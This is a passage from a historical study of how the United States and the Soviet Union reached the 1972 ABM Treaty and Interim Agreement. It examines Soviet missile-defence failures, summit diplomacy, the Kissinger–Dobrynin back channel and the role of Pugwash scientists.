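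The bargaining-chip claim is more convincing for the Interim Agreement than for the ABM Treaty. In the spring of 1970, when the United States had money for two sites and had finished neither, Moscow was ready to accept a very small defence on both sides. The prospect of an American system may have encouraged this, but evidently no more sites were needed. Moscow had wanted to settle ABMs separately from offensive missiles. If the Senate had rejected Safeguard in 1969, the Soviet Union would have had much of what it wanted without limiting its offensive missiles. The close vote to keep the system therefore probably helped Nixon to get the Interim Agreement's freeze on those missiles.

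Congress had more influence on how little defence the treaty allowed. In August 1970, with the talks under way, the Senate still voted 52 to 47 against removing $322.2 million for additional Safeguard sites, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 91st Congress > Senate > Vote 483*. The bargaining-chip argument may have held some of those votes. But senators who would fund Safeguard as a bargaining chip would not necessarily fund twelve sites, and Nixon could not insist on a right to build what Congress would not fund. Congress closed the Grand Forks site soon after it was finished, over the objections of President Gerald Ford. Burr calls this the first time that Congress had ended a nuclear weapons programme on its own.

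## How the Soviet Union came to accept limits on missile defence

Congress would not vote to pay for a large American missile defence. The Soviet government faced no such vote, and in the mid-1960s it hoped to extend the defence it was building around Moscow to the rest of the country. Yet in 1972 it signed a treaty banning nationwide defences, and according to the National Security Archive, it had proposed the explicit ban itself. Soviet leaders probably changed their minds more because their engineers had failed than because American arguments persuaded them.

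### The Soviet case for defence

Major General Nikolai Talensky set out the Soviet case in the Moscow journal *International Affairs* in October 1964. He argued that a defence against missiles threatens only a country that plans to attack. He also argued that a state relying on deterrence alone depends on its enemy's good sense, and that an effective defence would let it rely more on its own strength. McNamara later reached the opposite conclusion, largely because he assumed that an attacker could always overcome a defence by adding warheads. Talensky's argument works only if engineers can build a defence that is hard to overcome.

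Washington had already tried to interest Moscow in limits. On 16 January 1964, five days before Johnson proposed his freeze, William Foster, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, suggested to Dobrynin over lunch that both countries give up building a major ABM system. Foster thought such a system would cost at least $15–20 billion. Dobrynin describes the lunch in his memoirs, quoted in Nazarkin's *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (2021). Nazarkin, who was later a Soviet arms negotiator, sums up his government's view at the time as "defense is moral and offense is immoral".

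Kosygin held this view but knew the objection to it. Early in 1967 he told the British government he fully understood that defences were expensive and that building them on one side stimulated new offensive weapons on the other. But if every country could perfect its defences, he said, nuclear war would be "neutralized", according to a British record at the National Security Archive. Elsewhere in the Archive's British records, he called the American argument that missiles were cheaper than defences "obscurantism and misanthropy", though he added that Moscow had not yet made a final decision about ABMs.

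### What Kosygin said at Glassboro

The American records of the Glassboro summit of June 1967 are more complicated than the many accounts in which Kosygin simply refused to limit defences. Benjamin Read of the State Department later collected what the two sides had said on the subject in *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*.

On the morning of 23 June, Johnson complained that Moscow had agreed three months earlier to discuss ABMs and had done nothing since. Kosygin replied that the underlying problem was offensive weapons, not ABMs. Over lunch McNamara urged limits on both. Kosygin said he would agree if the Americans would consider "the entire complex of the arms race", and McNamara answered that this was what he had proposed. Despite this apparent agreement, Kosygin said in the afternoon that he was still shocked by a speech in which McNamara had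 called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones.

Two days later Kosygin again complained that the Americans wanted to discuss only defences, and Johnson again denied it. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that Kosygin then offered to come back from Moscow with a delegation of experts if Johnson really wanted to discuss disarmament. But Kosygin saw little chance of progress while the Vietnam War continued and the Middle East remained unsettled.

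When Kosygin rejected limits on defence alone, the United States was no longer proposing them. Its first approach had concentrated on ABMs, but by March 1967 Johnson had publicly agreed to include offensive weapons.

That August, American ambassador Llewellyn Thompson asked Dobrynin in Moscow what had gone wrong. Dobrynin thought there had probably been a misunderstanding, and that Johnson should have let McNamara speak to Kosygin privately instead of in front of a large lunch party. He added that opponents of an agreement could raise technical arguments that a diplomat could not dispute. In his letter to Secretary of State Dean Rusk, which the National Security Archive holds, Thompson took these opponents to be the Soviet military and inferred that the government had debated the question at length.

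The fullest study of the Soviet side is Pavel Podvig's Russian dissertation, *Противоракетная оборона как фактор стратегических взаимоотношений СССР/России и США в 1945-2003 гг* (2004). Podvig, a nuclear weapons specialist, warns against reading too much into Kosygin's answer, because Soviet leaders had not yet decided to build a nationwide defence. He also believes they had not considered how defences might affect the missile race. This goes too far, since Kosygin had described that effect to the British a few months before. Kosygin probably knew the argument, disliked it, and had no agreed Soviet position to offer in reply.

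### The trouble with the Moscow system

By 1964 Soviet designers planned to protect Moscow with a system called A-35. It would have 16 batteries of eight interceptors each, 128 in all. Each battery would fire two salvos to destroy one incoming missile. The system could therefore stop at most 16 warheads, when the United States already had over 1,000 long-range missiles.

The Soviet military wanted a better system. In November 1965 the Defence Council, a body of political and military leaders, considered a nationwide system called Aurora, designed by Grigory Kisunko's bureau, which was also responsible for A-35. Aurora was meant to stop up to 300 warheads, each accompanied by decoys. The council noted that it would be expensive and that its designers had not worked out how to tell decoys from warheads, but told them to continue. It also commissioned competing radar designs from two other institutes,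 which suggests that it had doubts about Kisunko's.

Kisunko's engineers hoped to identify the decoys by setting off a nuclear explosion among the approaching objects and watching how each one reacted, but their research showed that this would not fully solve the problem. Meanwhile, other Soviet engineers were developing decoys to defeat American defences, and by 1967 the armed forces had accepted a set for the large SS-9 missile. Soviet leaders could therefore learn from their own engineers, without relying on McNamara, that a defence could be fooled.

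The table compares the progress of the Soviet programme, as Podvig describes it, with the diplomacy.

| Date | Soviet missile defence | Diplomacy |
|---|---|---|
| June 1967 | Officials criticise the A-35 designers for delays and set up a review | Kosygin and Johnson meet at Glassboro |
| September 1967 | The review rejects Aurora and both competing radars | McNamara announces Sentinel |
| May–June 1968 | The leadership puts Kisunko in charge of designing a new nationwide defence | Five weeks later Gromyko says Moscow is ready for talks |
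| November–December 1968 | Two expert councils reject a plan to improve A-35 in stages | |
| November 1969 | | The talks open in Helsinki |
| Winter 1969–70 | Designers, officers and scientists conclude that a nationwide defence is impossible | |
| April 1970 | | Moscow shows interest in defending capitals only |
| June 1971 | The government stops A-35 at eight batteries | Three weeks earlier the two sides announce their understanding |

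Moscow agreed to negotiate before it had given up on a nationwide defence. Aurora's rejection in 1967 did not discredit the idea, and many of those involved saw the rejection as a chance to start again on a large scale. The question was settled only when a meeting between the first and second rounds of the talks approved further work on a defence against a single missile.

The designers of A-35, the missile defence system for Moscow, were having trouble making it effective. In 1970 the United States began to deploy Minuteman III, which carried three independently aimed warheads. On paper, eight batteries could stop eight warheads, so three of these missiles, with nine, would have overwhelmed them. A Soviet assessment that year found that A-35 could not protect Moscow from even one missile. After tests in early 1971, industry wanted the armed forces to adopt the system, but the armed forces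 wanted to send it back. They compromised by putting it into operation without formally adopting it, and the military got construction stopped at 64 interceptors, half the planned number.

American observers could see the cutback but not all the reasons for it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *History of Russia's Anti-ballistic Missile (ABM) System* (2002) dates the slowdown to 1968 and the completion of the 64 interceptors to 1969–70. According to Podvig, the system entered trial service only in December 1974, with dummies instead of live missiles in its launchers. The CIA suggested in August 1970 that Moscow had realised an attacker could saturate or exhaust the defence. A later Soviet document supports this assessment. According to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Very modest expectations* (2012), it described an upgraded version, on duty from 1979, as able to intercept a single ballistic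 missile "from some directions".

### Why Moscow wanted a treaty

These failures explain why the Soviet Union stopped trying to defend the whole country, but it could have stopped without a treaty. A treaty was worth signing only if it also restricted the United States, and the obvious motive for wanting that was fear that American engineers would do better.

Podvig plays this motive down. He grants that Soviet officials knew the Americans had better technology, but says they worried much more about the number of American missiles. At the first round of talks in 1969, the Soviet delegation was prepared to accept a complete ban on ABMs, partial limits or no limits at all, which does not suggest great alarm. But Kissinger reported to Nixon in January 1970 that Soviet delegates had expressed concern about Safeguard, and that their chief negotiator, Semenov, had called ABM systems destabilising.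 Perhaps Soviet leaders saw some advantage in stopping the American system once they had nothing comparable to give up, even if they did not fear it as it stood.

MIRVs worsened a problem that Soviet missile defence already faced. Soviet experts had already rejected Aurora because of decoys and the sheer number of missiles, although they could foresee MIRVs by then. The United States deployed MIRVs in 1970, after the decisive meeting or at about the same time. That deployment probably did more to stop construction around Moscow than to end hopes of a nationwide defence.

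There is less evidence about the role of cost. The Defence Council complained about the expense in 1965, and at Glassboro Kosygin said he was under great pressure to spend more on civilian needs. Yet the government kept paying for A-35 after its prospects had become poor, which Podvig attributes partly to designers and industrial ministries with an interest in continuing. In *Missile defense in Russia* (2017), Podvig argues that available technology and resources drove Soviet missile defence more than any strategy did. If so, Soviet leaders may have been slow to ask what a defence was for, and willing to drop it when the engineers had nothing promising to offer.

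Many Soviet policymakers first encountered the American argument that defences could be destabilising when they reviewed the first round of talks. Diplomats from the Foreign Ministry now took part in decisions that had belonged mainly to the military and industry, and unofficial contacts between scientists may have helped spread the idea. But this review took place in the same winter as the technical meeting. The new understanding of strategy and the collapse of the engineers' hopes both favoured accepting limits, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the decision.

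There is very little evidence about the discussions of the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. In November 1969 the Politburo set up a commission on the talks under Dmitry Ustinov, the party secretary for the defence industry. Its members included the foreign and defence ministers and the head of the KGB. The main inside account of the commission is *The Big Five* (1995) by Savel'yev and Detinov, who took part in the work from 1969 and relied primarily on their own experience. Podvig's account evidently draws on theirs. He can say only that the Politburo "apparently" approved the first Soviet proposals, and he infers what leaders thought largely from the weapons they paid for.

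This method can show when the leadership gave up on a project, but not whether Brezhnev cared most about decoys, money or relations with Washington. *Arms Control During Detente* (Sokov 2019) describes détente, the easing of tensions with the United States, as Brezhnev's personal project, which he steered through the Politburo. Brezhnev may have valued a missile defence treaty partly because it could be signed at a summit.

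### Defending only the capitals

In April 1970 the United States offered to let each country defend only its capital, apparently without expecting the Soviet Union to accept. Kissinger had advised Nixon in January that the Soviets probably wanted a limited system against attacks by third countries, and Nixon wrote in the margin, "This is what they will insist on."

The offer suited the Soviet Union very well. It could keep A-35 and had just abandoned its plans for anything larger. The United States would have to give up its sites in Montana and North Dakota and ask Congress for a new one around Washington. Helmut Sonnenfeldt, one of Kissinger's aides, thought at first that the Soviets would soon back out, but in August they firmly repeated that they accepted the offer.

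That month the Americans also suggested banning ABMs, hoping to make a broad agreement on strategic arms more attractive to Moscow. The Soviet response was neutral. Podvig does not rule out that the two sides could have agreed on a ban if the Americans had persisted, but Nixon later forbade his delegation to pursue it. By August 1971 Kissinger regretted even the capitals-only offer. "I often make mistakes but usually I know why afterward," he told Harold Brown, but he could not explain this one.

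### The two sides exchange positions

In 1967 the United States mainly wanted to limit defences, while the Soviet Union insisted on including offensive weapons. By December 1970 these positions had roughly reversed, and Moscow formally proposed a treaty on ABMs alone.

Changes in the two arsenals help explain why the Soviet Union came to accept limits on missile defence. In 1967 it was far behind in ICBMs and still hoped to build a nationwide defence. A treaty on defences alone would have ended that hope and left the American missile lead in place. By late 1970 the Soviet Union was ahead in ICBMs and still building them, while its defence programme was failing. It would now have given up little under the same treaty, which would have stopped Safeguard, the American missile defence system. The United States would have lost its best bargaining chip without slowing the Soviet build-up.

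The delegations were also deadlocked over offensive weapons, mainly because Moscow wanted to count American aircraft based in Europe. Kissinger had weakened his own side's position early in 1970 by secretly telling Dobrynin that the United States might consider a limited agreement. The American delegation, unaware of this, kept arguing for a comprehensive one.

### The back channel and the understanding of 20 May 1971

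Kissinger and Dobrynin began to discuss a compromise in January 1971. By 28 January they were working on an ABM agreement combined with a freeze on strategic missiles, leaving the exact terms to the official negotiators. It was harder to settle whether the two would be concluded at the same time, because if the ABM treaty came first, Moscow would have what it wanted and little reason to hurry over the freeze.

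The secrecy nearly caused a quarrel. In early May Semenov suggested to Gerard Smith, his American counterpart in Vienna, that they settle ABMs first and a freeze afterwards. The proposal was out of date, because Dobrynin was already moving towards negotiating both at the same time. Kissinger feared that the delegations would reach an agreement before he did and deprive the White House of the credit. On 11 May he told Dobrynin by telephone that Nixon would take it as a "personal affront", and accused him of lying about keeping their talks confidential. Dobrynin replied that the delegation was only "fishing". Kissinger then used the incident to press for a quick settlement, and the two governments announced one on 20 May.

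| Question | Soviet aim | American aim | Result on 20 May 1971 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to limit first | ABMs | ABMs and offensive missiles together | An ABM treaty, with some limits on offensive weapons negotiated at the same time |
| Where to allow ABMs | Around the capitals | No commitment yet | Left open |
| American aircraft in Europe | Include them | Exclude them | Postponed |
| A comprehensive agreement on offensive weapons | Later | Originally at once | Later |

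Moscow gave up its demand to settle ABMs separately, and Washington stopped seeking a comprehensive agreement. Kissinger also got Dobrynin to drop the demand that the two sides treat the defence of capitals as already agreed. But he had casually let Dobrynin leave submarine missiles out of the freeze, which caused a fierce argument when other American officials found out.

Semenov's approach to Smith suggests that the official delegations might have reached a similar bargain without the back channel, though perhaps with the ABM treaty first. The back channel was more clearly useful for tying the two agreements together. The delegations still had to spend the following year negotiating the ABM Treaty article by article.

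### Vulnerability as a fact and as a goal

A government can accept its people's vulnerability to nuclear attack either as a fact or as a goal. If it accepts vulnerability as a fact, it knows it cannot protect its people now but would build a good defence as soon as its engineers could provide one. A government that accepts vulnerability as a goal would refuse even a good defence, because it believes that peace is safer when both societies are exposed. Either attitude could have led a government to sign the ABM Treaty.

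Podvig argues that the superpowers accepted their vulnerability to each other's missiles only because they could not change it, and that the treaty recorded this situation, which neither had chosen. The United States had tried to escape Soviet retaliation, first by building more missiles and then by designing defences, and had failed. The Soviet Union gave up its own missile defence because it would not work.

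The Soviet Union's later actions mostly support Podvig. Its engineers continued to design a new missile defence system for Moscow, A-135, and from the 1970s they explored lasers and weapons in space. The first plan for A-135 placed radars 300 and 600 kilometres from Moscow, well beyond the 150 kilometres that the treaty allowed. Soviet negotiators had not tried to protect this plan, and the designers changed it after the signing. Podvig takes this as evidence that A-135 had little political support, not that anyone had come to welcome vulnerability. The Soviet proposal to ban nationwide defences explicitly could suggest that some had, but it also made sense for a country that expected to lose a technological race.

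Americans disagreed bitterly about whether Soviet war planners accepted either idea. In 1977 Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, argued from Soviet military writings that they did not, and that Soviet officers believed a country could win a nuclear war if it struck first and protected its population. Raymond Garthoff, the former SALT delegate, replied that the Soviet armed forces' confidential journal showed that commanders accepted mutual deterrence.

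According to Podvig, Soviet missiles in the 1960s were too few and too inaccurate to prevent devastating American retaliation, even after a Soviet surprise attack, so planners had little choice but to accept that their country was vulnerable. Around the end of the decade the government decided to put its missiles in stronger silos, which would help them survive an attack so that they could be used to retaliate.

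During the 1970s, however, MIRVs and better accuracy increased the ability of Soviet ICBMs to destroy protected targets more than fiftyfold. This gave Soviet planners the option of striking first at American missiles, which Pipes's supporters could cite as evidence. But a planner may want to destroy as many enemy missiles as possible while knowing that enough will survive to ruin his country, so the weapons alone are not enough to establish what Soviet officers believed.

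The same doubt applies to American policy. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) notes that recent scholars of SALT question whether Washington set out to preserve mutual vulnerability, and argue that it was competing much harder than older accounts suggest. In 1969 Kissinger objected that an ABM ban would strengthen Soviet retaliation, which he would hardly have done if he had regarded American vulnerability as a goal.

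## Pugwash and other contacts between scientists

At Glassboro in 1967, Kosygin said he was shocked by McNamara's case against missile defence. By the end of 1969, the chief Soviet negotiator was calling such defences destabilising. One explanation is that American scientists persuaded their Soviet colleagues, who then persuaded their government. The physicist Frank von Hippel gives this explanation in slides on the website of Pugwash (2025), the organisation that ran the best-known meetings between scientists. There is fairly good evidence that some Soviet scientists changed their minds, but much less evidence that they changed Soviet policy.

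### Who met and who paid

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs take their name from the Canadian village where 22 scientists, four of them Soviet, met in 1957. Two years earlier, the philosopher Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein had issued a manifesto against the nuclear arms race. The businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for the first meeting. Participants met in private and were supposed to speak as individuals, not for their governments.

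Soviet participants could do this only up to a point. Their government decided who could attend, watched those who went, and hoped to use the conferences for propaganda. According to Rani's essay *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, they had to avoid contradicting official policy too openly while convincing Western colleagues that they were more than mouthpieces. This control had weakened by the mid-1960s, though the government still monitored participants.

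The Americans were freer but not independent of their government. Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019) note in *Article Review Forum No. 852* that some kept in close touch with the White House, partly to show the Soviets that they were worth talking to. In the early 1960s the State Department also forbade advisers to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency from holding bilateral talks with Soviet scientists under Pugwash's auspices.

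A smaller group, usually called the Soviet-American Disarmament Study, grew out of these contacts. Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist, chaired the American side from 1963 with Ford Foundation funding. His counterpart was Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences who also led the Soviet Pugwash delegation. The group held its first session in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in June 1964.

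The two sides met less often than later accounts might suggest. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' archive guide, *RG XXI-B*, mentions a second session in Moscow on 29 March 1965, but that session may never have taken place. The guide's list of folders includes an American meeting to prepare for Moscow on 25 April, and in December 1967 Doty regretted that the two sides had not kept in close contact for three years.

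### The Udaipur paper

In January 1964, at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on the dangers of putting ABMs around cities. Ruina had recently directed the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, and Gell-Mann was a leading theoretical physicist. In a 1997 interview, Gell-Mann named a third presenter, Carl Kaysen, who had just left the White House.

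Besides their objections about the arms race and first strikes, American opponents of missile defence thought that a partial defence was of little use against nuclear weapons. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jack Ruina* (1986), Ruina explained why with an example about bombers. If defenders shoot down 10 percent of the bombers on each raid, a force of 100 falls to 90 after the first raid, 81 after the second and about 35 after the tenth. That may be good enough against ordinary bombs, but if each bomber carries a nuclear weapon, the 90 that survive the first raid can destroy 90 cities.

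The Americans showed their paper to the Soviet delegation before circulating it. Gell-Mann recalled that at breakfast the next morning, Millionshchikov cited Niels Bohr's remark that a correct theory in physics had to be crazy, and said the paper easily met that standard. Millionshchikov said people in Moscow asked him what Soviet scientists could do to protect them from American missiles, and that a government that refused to defend them would not receive a single vote at the next election. The Americans tried not to laugh. Gell-Mann thought most of the other Soviet delegates were afraid to speak.

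Gell-Mann told this story 33 years later and may not have remembered it accurately. In the same interview he said that the idea of a ban then "caught hold a little bit in both governments", but he misdated the Glassboro summit to 1965. The Soviet delegates may also have had a more practical objection that he did not mention. One of them, the historian Vladimir Khvostov, remembered the Americans at Udaipur as unwilling to discuss offensive and defensive weapons together.

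### From Udaipur to Moscow

Millionshchikov seems to have changed his mind within the year. Rani reports that two American scientists who saw him before and after attributed the change to informal meetings in between, though accounts of his views differ. His is the best-documented change of mind by a Soviet scientist.

General Talensky is a less encouraging case. Jeremy Stone, a young American researcher who presented a paper at the Cambridge session in June 1964, recalled that a Soviet general and historian was in the audience. The transcript, Russian Peace and Democracy's *Jeremy Stone (FAS), 1995*, spells the name "Tetlensky", but this was almost certainly Talensky. Missile defence was one of the session's subjects. Four months later Talensky published his defence of ABM systems in *International Affairs*, so either the Americans had not persuaded him or he could not say in print that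 they had.

The study group met in Moscow on 28–30 December 1967. American officials briefed Doty's group beforehand. According to *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967), most of those at the briefing thought the best result would be to bring the Soviet government to official talks. Foy Kohler of the State Department advised the scientists not to say "freeze", because the word had acquired bad connotations. He also thought they should have no formal link with the American embassy.

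The seven Americans included Ruina, Jerome Wiesner, who had been Kennedy's science adviser, and Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor. The ten Soviet participants included the physicists Lev Artsimovich and Pyotr Kapitsa, and Georgy Arbatov, a specialist on the United States. Alexander Shchukin, a radio engineer, was deputy head of the Military-Industrial Commission, which oversaw weapons programmes. According to the National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow*, the observers included a general from the General Staff, a first deputy defence minister, a Foreign Ministry official and a KGB colonel.

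The meeting adopted the Soviet side's proposed agenda. One item was how to reduce ABM systems and keep them "thin". Another was how to cut nuclear forces to a "minimum umbrella", the small deterrent that Gromyko had proposed keeping during disarmament. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' confidential record, *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, describes the first day's conversation in detail.

Doty said that thin defences would not upset mutual deterrence, but that each side might suspect the other of planning to thicken them. Shchukin asked whether ABMs had led the United States to develop MIRVs. George Rathjens, an American weapons analyst, said that they had, and that the Americans were perhaps overreacting. Shchukin also asked whether the Americans wanted to abolish offensive weapons but keep defences. Wiesner replied that ABMs might be useful if both countries had agreed to have no missiles,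 because ABMs could stop a few hidden ones. He said that a defence would be "extremely unsettling" if each country kept 100 or 200 missiles.

The Americans had also moved towards the Soviet position. Khvostov was pleased that they discussed offence and defence together, and said this was new since Udaipur. Wiesner explained that in 1964 his colleagues were only beginning to assess the effects of ABMs, and agreed that the two had to be linked. Millionshchikov called this a definite advance. The American government had publicly accepted the link nine months earlier, so the scientists were catching up with official policy on this point.

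The meaning of the Soviet agenda is less clear. So many officials attended that the scientists had probably cleared it with their government. The scientists may have persuaded officials that defences should stay thin, or officials may have used the scientists to test American reactions. Officials also had an engineering reason to be interested in thin defences, because a Soviet review had rejected Aurora, the proposed nationwide defence, that September.

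### Two versions of the causal claim

In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the American political scientist Matthew Evangelista makes the fullest case for the scientists' influence on Moscow. The publisher describes it as the first book on how these activists affected the Soviet side. Evangelista argues that Soviet Pugwash members had access to political leaders, that Americans changed these members' views of missile defence, and that the members then helped change Soviet policy.

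Emanuel Adler, a scholar of international relations, had made a related argument in 1992. He described the American experts who developed the theory of arms control as an "epistemic community", a network of specialists who share beliefs about how something works and what policy should follow. He argued that the American government adopted their ideas as the basis of its negotiating position, and that the ideas then spread to the Soviet Union and ended up in the ABM Treaty.

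Adler's account does not depend on Pugwash, because McNamara at Glassboro or the American delegation in Helsinki could have carried the theory to Moscow. Officials had started doing so as early as the scientists, since Foster had lunch with Dobrynin in the same month as the Udaipur conference. Evangelista's account requires the scientists to have achieved something that the diplomats did not.

Contacts between scientists may have had some advantages. Rani points out that American articles on missile defence discussed American interests, whereas in conversation a scientist could explain why limits would also be good for the Soviet Union. Soviet scientists had also known some of the American scientists for years and had more reason to trust them than Soviet leaders had to trust McNamara.

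### Access to the leadership

Soviet Pugwash members were well placed to be heard by their government. Anushavan Arzumanian, who directed Moscow's main institute for international relations and sat on the governing body of the Academy of Sciences, was active in Pugwash until his death in 1965, according to a Pugwash obituary (1965). Others knew members of the government's arms control commission or worked under senior scientists whom Brezhnev and Kosygin respected.

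State control of the Soviet delegates gave the scientists a way to reach the Soviet government, though it is usually cited as a reason to doubt their influence, because a delegate under instructions may only pretend to be persuaded. Officials who monitored the meetings had to listen to the arguments, and Evangelista suggests that one Pugwash participant who worked for the KGB could have reported directly to the top leadership. At a conference in 1967 a leading Soviet scientist supported limits on ABMs while a Soviet military official opposed them, and the disagreement came to the leaders' attention.

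None of this shows what the scientists told the leaders. Rani finds only very limited evidence that they appealed directly to the leaders. But few records of any advice to Soviet leaders on arms control are available, so the scarcity of evidence is not strong proof that they made no such appeals.

### Whether the scientists changed their minds because of the meetings

Soviet Pugwash members did not at first accept that each country should remain able to destroy the other. Evangelista and colleagues say that the Americans worked hard to persuade them. Millionshchikov appears to have changed his mind, which makes it likely that others followed.

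Some Soviet scientists would probably have turned against missile defence without Pugwash. Evangelista himself found Soviet citizens, including scientists, who never attended but came to oppose missile defence after reading American arguments and thinking about the technology. He considers them unusually independent, so they may not be a good guide to what a senior academician would have concluded alone.

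In the 1980s, a group of Soviet scientists wrote to the Federation of American Scientists that American physicists had helped convince senior Soviet physicists in the late 1960s that missile defence was futile and counterproductive. Von Hippel, then the federation's chairman, describes the letter in Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers*, so his account is not fully independent support for his slides. The Soviet group had formed in 1983, after President Ronald Reagan proposed a new American missile defence, and was asking American scientists whether they still held their old views. It therefore had good reason to stress that Americans had earlier persuaded Soviet physicists.

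The letter also combines the argument that decoys could defeat a defence with the argument that even a working defence could be harmful. The two could have had different effects, because Soviet engineers already knew the first and were more likely to learn the second from Americans.

### Whether Soviet policy followed

If the scientists were changing policy, one would expect Soviet interest in missile defence to decline after their meetings. The dates fit this badly.

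| Date | Contacts between scientists | Soviet plans for nationwide defence |
|---|---|---|
| January 1964 | Millionshchikov rejects the Udaipur paper | |
| June 1964 | The study group meets in Cambridge | |
| November 1965 | | The Defence Council tells Aurora's designers to continue |
| September 1967 | | A technical review rejects Aurora |
| December 1967 | Soviet scientists propose keeping defences thin | |
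| May–June 1968 | | The leadership orders a new design |
| October 1969 | Pugwash meets at Sochi, and the study group in Moscow | |
| Winter 1969–70 | | Designers, officers and scientists conclude that a nationwide defence is impossible |

The order of May–June 1968 is the fact that fits Evangelista's account least well. Senior defence officials had attended the Moscow meeting, yet five months later the Soviet leadership was trying again to defend the whole country. It stopped when its own experts said this could not be done.

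The meetings of October 1969 fit the theory better. In February, the American physicist Bernard Feld had suggested that the Sochi conference discuss a freeze on offensive and defensive missiles (Feld (1969), in *Proposals for Sochi agenda*). The study group then met in Moscow on 30 October, 18 days before the official talks opened in Helsinki. Soviet officials were then preparing their positions, and scientists who accepted the American argument may have helped them to see a limit on ABMs as more than a concession. But the Soviet delegation in Helsinki would have accepted no limits at all, so it was evidently not committed to the idea.

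The Soviet government later used the American reasoning in public and in private talks. Evangelista takes this as a sign that somebody had explained the argument to the leaders. Soviet negotiators could also have adopted it because it was the easiest way to reach an agreement with the Americans, whatever they themselves believed.

Rani considers two explanations about equally likely. Either the leaders' technical advisers all doubted that an effective defence was possible, and the leaders would have agreed to limits without accepting the theory, or some advisers still hoped for one and the scientists' warnings were crucial. The Soviet records that Podvig describes make the first more likely, since the engineers had given up on an effective defence before Moscow accepted the capitals-only offer. The scientists probably made the treaty easier to justify in Moscow and may have brought it forward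 somewhat, but the engineering failure alone would have made a limit on defences acceptable.

### What a Soviet document would have to show

Much of the evidence for the scientists' influence comes from people who took part and had reason to think it mattered. As early as July 1964, Pugwash claimed in its newsletter that there was "little doubt" its discussions had inspired Gromyko's 1962 proposal for a minimum deterrent (Pugwash, 1964). Such claims are hard to check, partly because the meetings were private (Rubinson, 2019). Kubbig (1998), who used sources that earlier scholars had not examined systematically, concludes that they show Pugwash was important as a forum for communication but also show its limits.

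A Soviet document could settle the question if it met three conditions. It would have to date from before the winter of 1969–70, when the engineers gave up. It would also have to come from the people making the decision, such as the Defence Council or Ustinov's commission on the talks, and attribute its argument to scientists who had met the Americans. Most importantly, it would have to recommend limits even if Soviet engineers could build a good defence, because the United States would respond with more missiles or become more afraid of a first strike. A paper that recommended limits only because decoys would defeat the system would support the engineering explanation instead.

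No document that Evangelista or Podvig is known to have found meets all three. Evangelista worked in the archives of the Academy of Sciences, the party's Central Committee and the Foreign Ministry, but said in 1994 that the Soviet archives held less than one might hope, according to notes of a conversation in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*. He found one document particularly valuable, a draft report by Millionshchikov on the first 15 years of Pugwash. In 1972 Millionshchikov listed the ABM Treaty among the agreements that had drawn on proposals discussed at Pugwash, according to Peace Magazine's *Pugwash and the Bomb*. But the report dates from 24 September 1972, four months after the treaty was signed, and he was writing it to persuade the government to keep supporting Pugwash.

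## Vietnam, Czechoslovakia and Nixon's review

The Vietnam War, the invasion of Czechoslovakia and Nixon's policy review mostly affected when the two governments were willing to meet, while missile numbers and failing defences affected the terms each would accept.

Neither the Vietnam War nor the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia made it impossible to find terms that both governments would accept. When Nixon and Brezhnev signed SALT I, American forces were still fighting in Vietnam and Soviet troops were still in Czechoslovakia. Both events could have postponed the agreement, however, by keeping the two governments from meeting, even if the possible terms stayed much the same. The dates allow a fair estimate of how long any delay lasted.

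### Relations after the bombing of North Vietnam

On 1 February 1965 the Soviet leaders invited Johnson to visit their country. Within days, while Kosygin was visiting Hanoi, Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnam in reprisal for a communist attack in the South. The Office of the Historian's *Summary* says that mobs attacked the American embassy in Moscow on 9 February and 4 March, clearly under official guidance. Kosygin later told Foy Kohler, the American ambassador, that relations could improve only if Johnson could "extract himself from Vietnam".

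By 1966 American diplomats in Moscow were calling this a "controlled" freeze. Soviet leaders kept denouncing the United States but still did business with it when they considered that overwhelmingly in their own interest. They signed agreements on civil aviation and cultural exchanges, which Gromyko called "minor matters", and negotiated seriously over the Outer Space Treaty. Kohler thought they wanted it because they could not afford an arms race in space.

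Vietnam is hard to blame for holding up talks on strategic arms in 1965, because Washington had not yet proposed separate talks with Moscow. It was still offering the 1964 freeze, with inspectors. A report that Gerard Smith sent to the White House in 1969 dates the first discussions of bilateral talks to January 1966 (Smith (1969), in *NSSM-28 Report*). Johnson formally proposed the talks a year after those discussions.

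### Letters and answers, 1966–1968

In December 1966 Dobrynin told Llewellyn Thompson that Moscow was interested in limiting both offensive and defensive weapons. A Soviet message of 18 January 1967 was less encouraging, according to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, because it tied such limits closely to general and complete disarmament. Thompson, the newly appointed ambassador, delivered Johnson's proposal to Gromyko on 27 January, the day the two countries signed the Outer Space Treaty.

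The table shows how long Moscow took to answer this and later approaches. The dates come from the agency's history and from documents published by the Office of the Historian.

| American approach | Soviet answer | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January 1967: proposes talks | 28 February: willing in principle | 32 |
| 23 March 1967: suggests starting in Moscow on 12 April | None | |
| 22 January 1968: stresses the urgency of limits | None at the time | |
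| 3 May 1968: suggests announcing talks at the UN | 21 June: hopes to exchange views "before long" | 49 |
| 22 June 1968: suggests an announcement on 1 July | 27 June: accepts | 5 |
| 30 July 1968: agrees to Geneva | 20 August: proposes 30 September | 21 |
| 11 June 1969: offers 30 or 31 July | 20 October: proposes 17 November | 131 |

Something evidently changed in Moscow in the spring of 1968. Smith reported "no ready and complete explanation" of the earlier stalling, but said there had been considerable opposition inside the Soviet government, apparently centred on the military. The CIA also expected Soviet officers to be suspicious of disarmament talks, but questioned whether anyone could document their opposition precisely enough to guide American tactics. It pointed out that generals outside the missile forces might welcome limits, which could free money for their own troops.

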